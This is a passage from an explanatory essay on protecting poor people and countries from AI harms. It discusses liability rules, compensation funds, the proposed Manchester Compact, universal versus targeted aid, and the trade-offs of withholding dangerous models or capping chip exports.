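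In the EU, new product liability rules will apply to software sold from 9 December 2026. Victims will be able to claim for death, injury and damaged property without proving that the company was careless. They will still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although courts can presume this in some very complex cases. AI may hurt many poor people through the loss of a job or benefit payment, but they won't be able to claim for that loss alone.

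Compensation can also repeat existing inequality. The fund for victims of the September 2001 attacks based its awards partly on what the dead would have earned, so families received from $250,000 to more than $7 million. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, later argued that every family should have received the same amount. A fund for AI disasters could pay equal sums, and AI companies could finance it in advance through a levy. American vaccine makers already pay a levy of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine covers. The money goes into a fund for people injured by vaccines, who do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The hardest part of compensating people for AI injuries would be establishing that AI had caused them.

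### A say for poorer countries

People in poor countries depend on decisions by governments they can't vote for. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body looked at seven international AI governance initiatives and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none.

The newest proposal is the Manchester Compact. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, and that Britain will seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

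Disclosure would be especially useful to countries that can't test models themselves. A health ministry in Malawi could learn, before a pathogen reached the country, that a model had helped someone make it. But no low-income country is a member of the G20 in its own right. The African Union, which has had a seat since 2023, represents 55 states with very different interests. The compact is also only a proposal, and its published aims don't mention money for poorer countries or give them any power over its rules.

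The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is an example of a stronger arrangement. Developing countries got extra time to comply and, from 1991, a fund to cover their costs, run by a committee split equally between developed and developing countries. The treaty phased out nearly all the chemicals it targeted. But rich countries had a strong reason to be generous, because factories in India or China could have undone the cuts rich countries made. Few poor countries could build a dangerous AI model, so they have less to offer in return. Their best bargaining points may be disease surveillance and cooperation against cybercrime, where weakness in one country can endanger the rest.

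### Should protection be automatic or aimed at the poor?

The theory of fundamental causes suggests that protection narrows the gap most when people don't need money, knowledge or connections to get it. The measures discussed so far differ a good deal in what they demand of a poor person:

| Measure | Factor it mainly changes | What a poor person needs in order to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous abilities out of public models | Hazard exposure | Nothing |
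| Automatic security updates | Hazard exposure | A device or service that still gets them |
| Vaccine sharing | Susceptibility | A clinic within reach that has doses |
| Help during power cuts | Coping capacity | A place on the right register |
| Income support | Coping capacity | Proof of eligibility, or an account the government can pay into |
| Liability | Voice | Evidence that AI was involved, and a lawyer or a government willing to sue |

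Automatic protection gives much of the money to people who could manage without it. Suppose a government has $100 million to help a country of 10 million people, two million of them poor, after an AI-enabled attack. It could give everyone $10. Or it could try to give each poor person $50, using records that miss 30% of the poor and include an equal number of people who aren't poor. Poor people would then receive $70 million instead of $20 million, but 600,000 of them would get nothing.

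Errors of that size are realistic. A 2018 study of nine African countries by Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle found that the usual method of identifying poor people, which estimates poverty from things like housing and family size, missed many of them. Giving the same amount to everyone, or to all members of simple categories such as families with children, reduced poverty almost as much.

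AI can help target aid faster, though not always more accurately. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo used satellite images and mobile phone records to find poor people and sent them money by phone. Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues found that this missed 4% to 21% fewer of the intended recipients than choosing poor areas or occupations, the government's other practical option. Choosing people from a full register of households would have missed fewer still, but Togo didn't have one. People without a phone were left out.

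Speed may matter more than precision in an emergency. A sensible compromise is to pay everyone in the affected area immediately, then recover some of the money from richer people through taxes. This works less well in countries where few people pay income tax. After the benefit scandals, governments should also be wary of using automated demands to recover the money.

### Is it better to stop dangerous models at the source?

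Some people who work on AI governance think that all these remedies come too late, and that poor countries would gain most if nobody released dangerous models. Withholding models that can help with biological weapons protects even a village with no clinic. People who doubt that most poor countries could adapt in time have especially good reason to prefer this approach.

The argument is strongest for engineered pandemics, where one failure could kill millions and treatment would reach poor countries last. It is weaker for fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, since criminals can already do much of the damage with models that anyone can download. Controls at the source can also fail, and a country that relied on them alone would then have no other protection. They also would not help a clerk whose job disappears because a safe model does it more cheaply.

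Restrictions could also lead to deaths if they delayed useful AI. In a 2025 study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, OpenAI and the clinics' operator, Penda Health, compared clinicians who had an AI assistant with those who did not. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, though their patients did not report significantly better results. The benefit could be larger where doctors are scarce.

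Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose that holding back a model for a year would lead to 10,000 more deaths in poor countries, but would also lower the chance of a pandemic that would kill five million people there. The delay would prevent as many deaths as it caused, on average, if it lowered that chance by 0.2 percentage points.

The breadth of a restriction matters just as much. The Nairobi assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model far less capable than those that now worry governments, so a delay that applied only to the most dangerous new models would not have stopped it. In January 2025, by contrast, the American government announced broad caps on the advanced AI chips that most countries could buy, exempting 18 close allies, nearly all of them rich. It withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. If the caps had lasted, many poorer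 countries would have found it harder to build their own AI services, including harmless ones.
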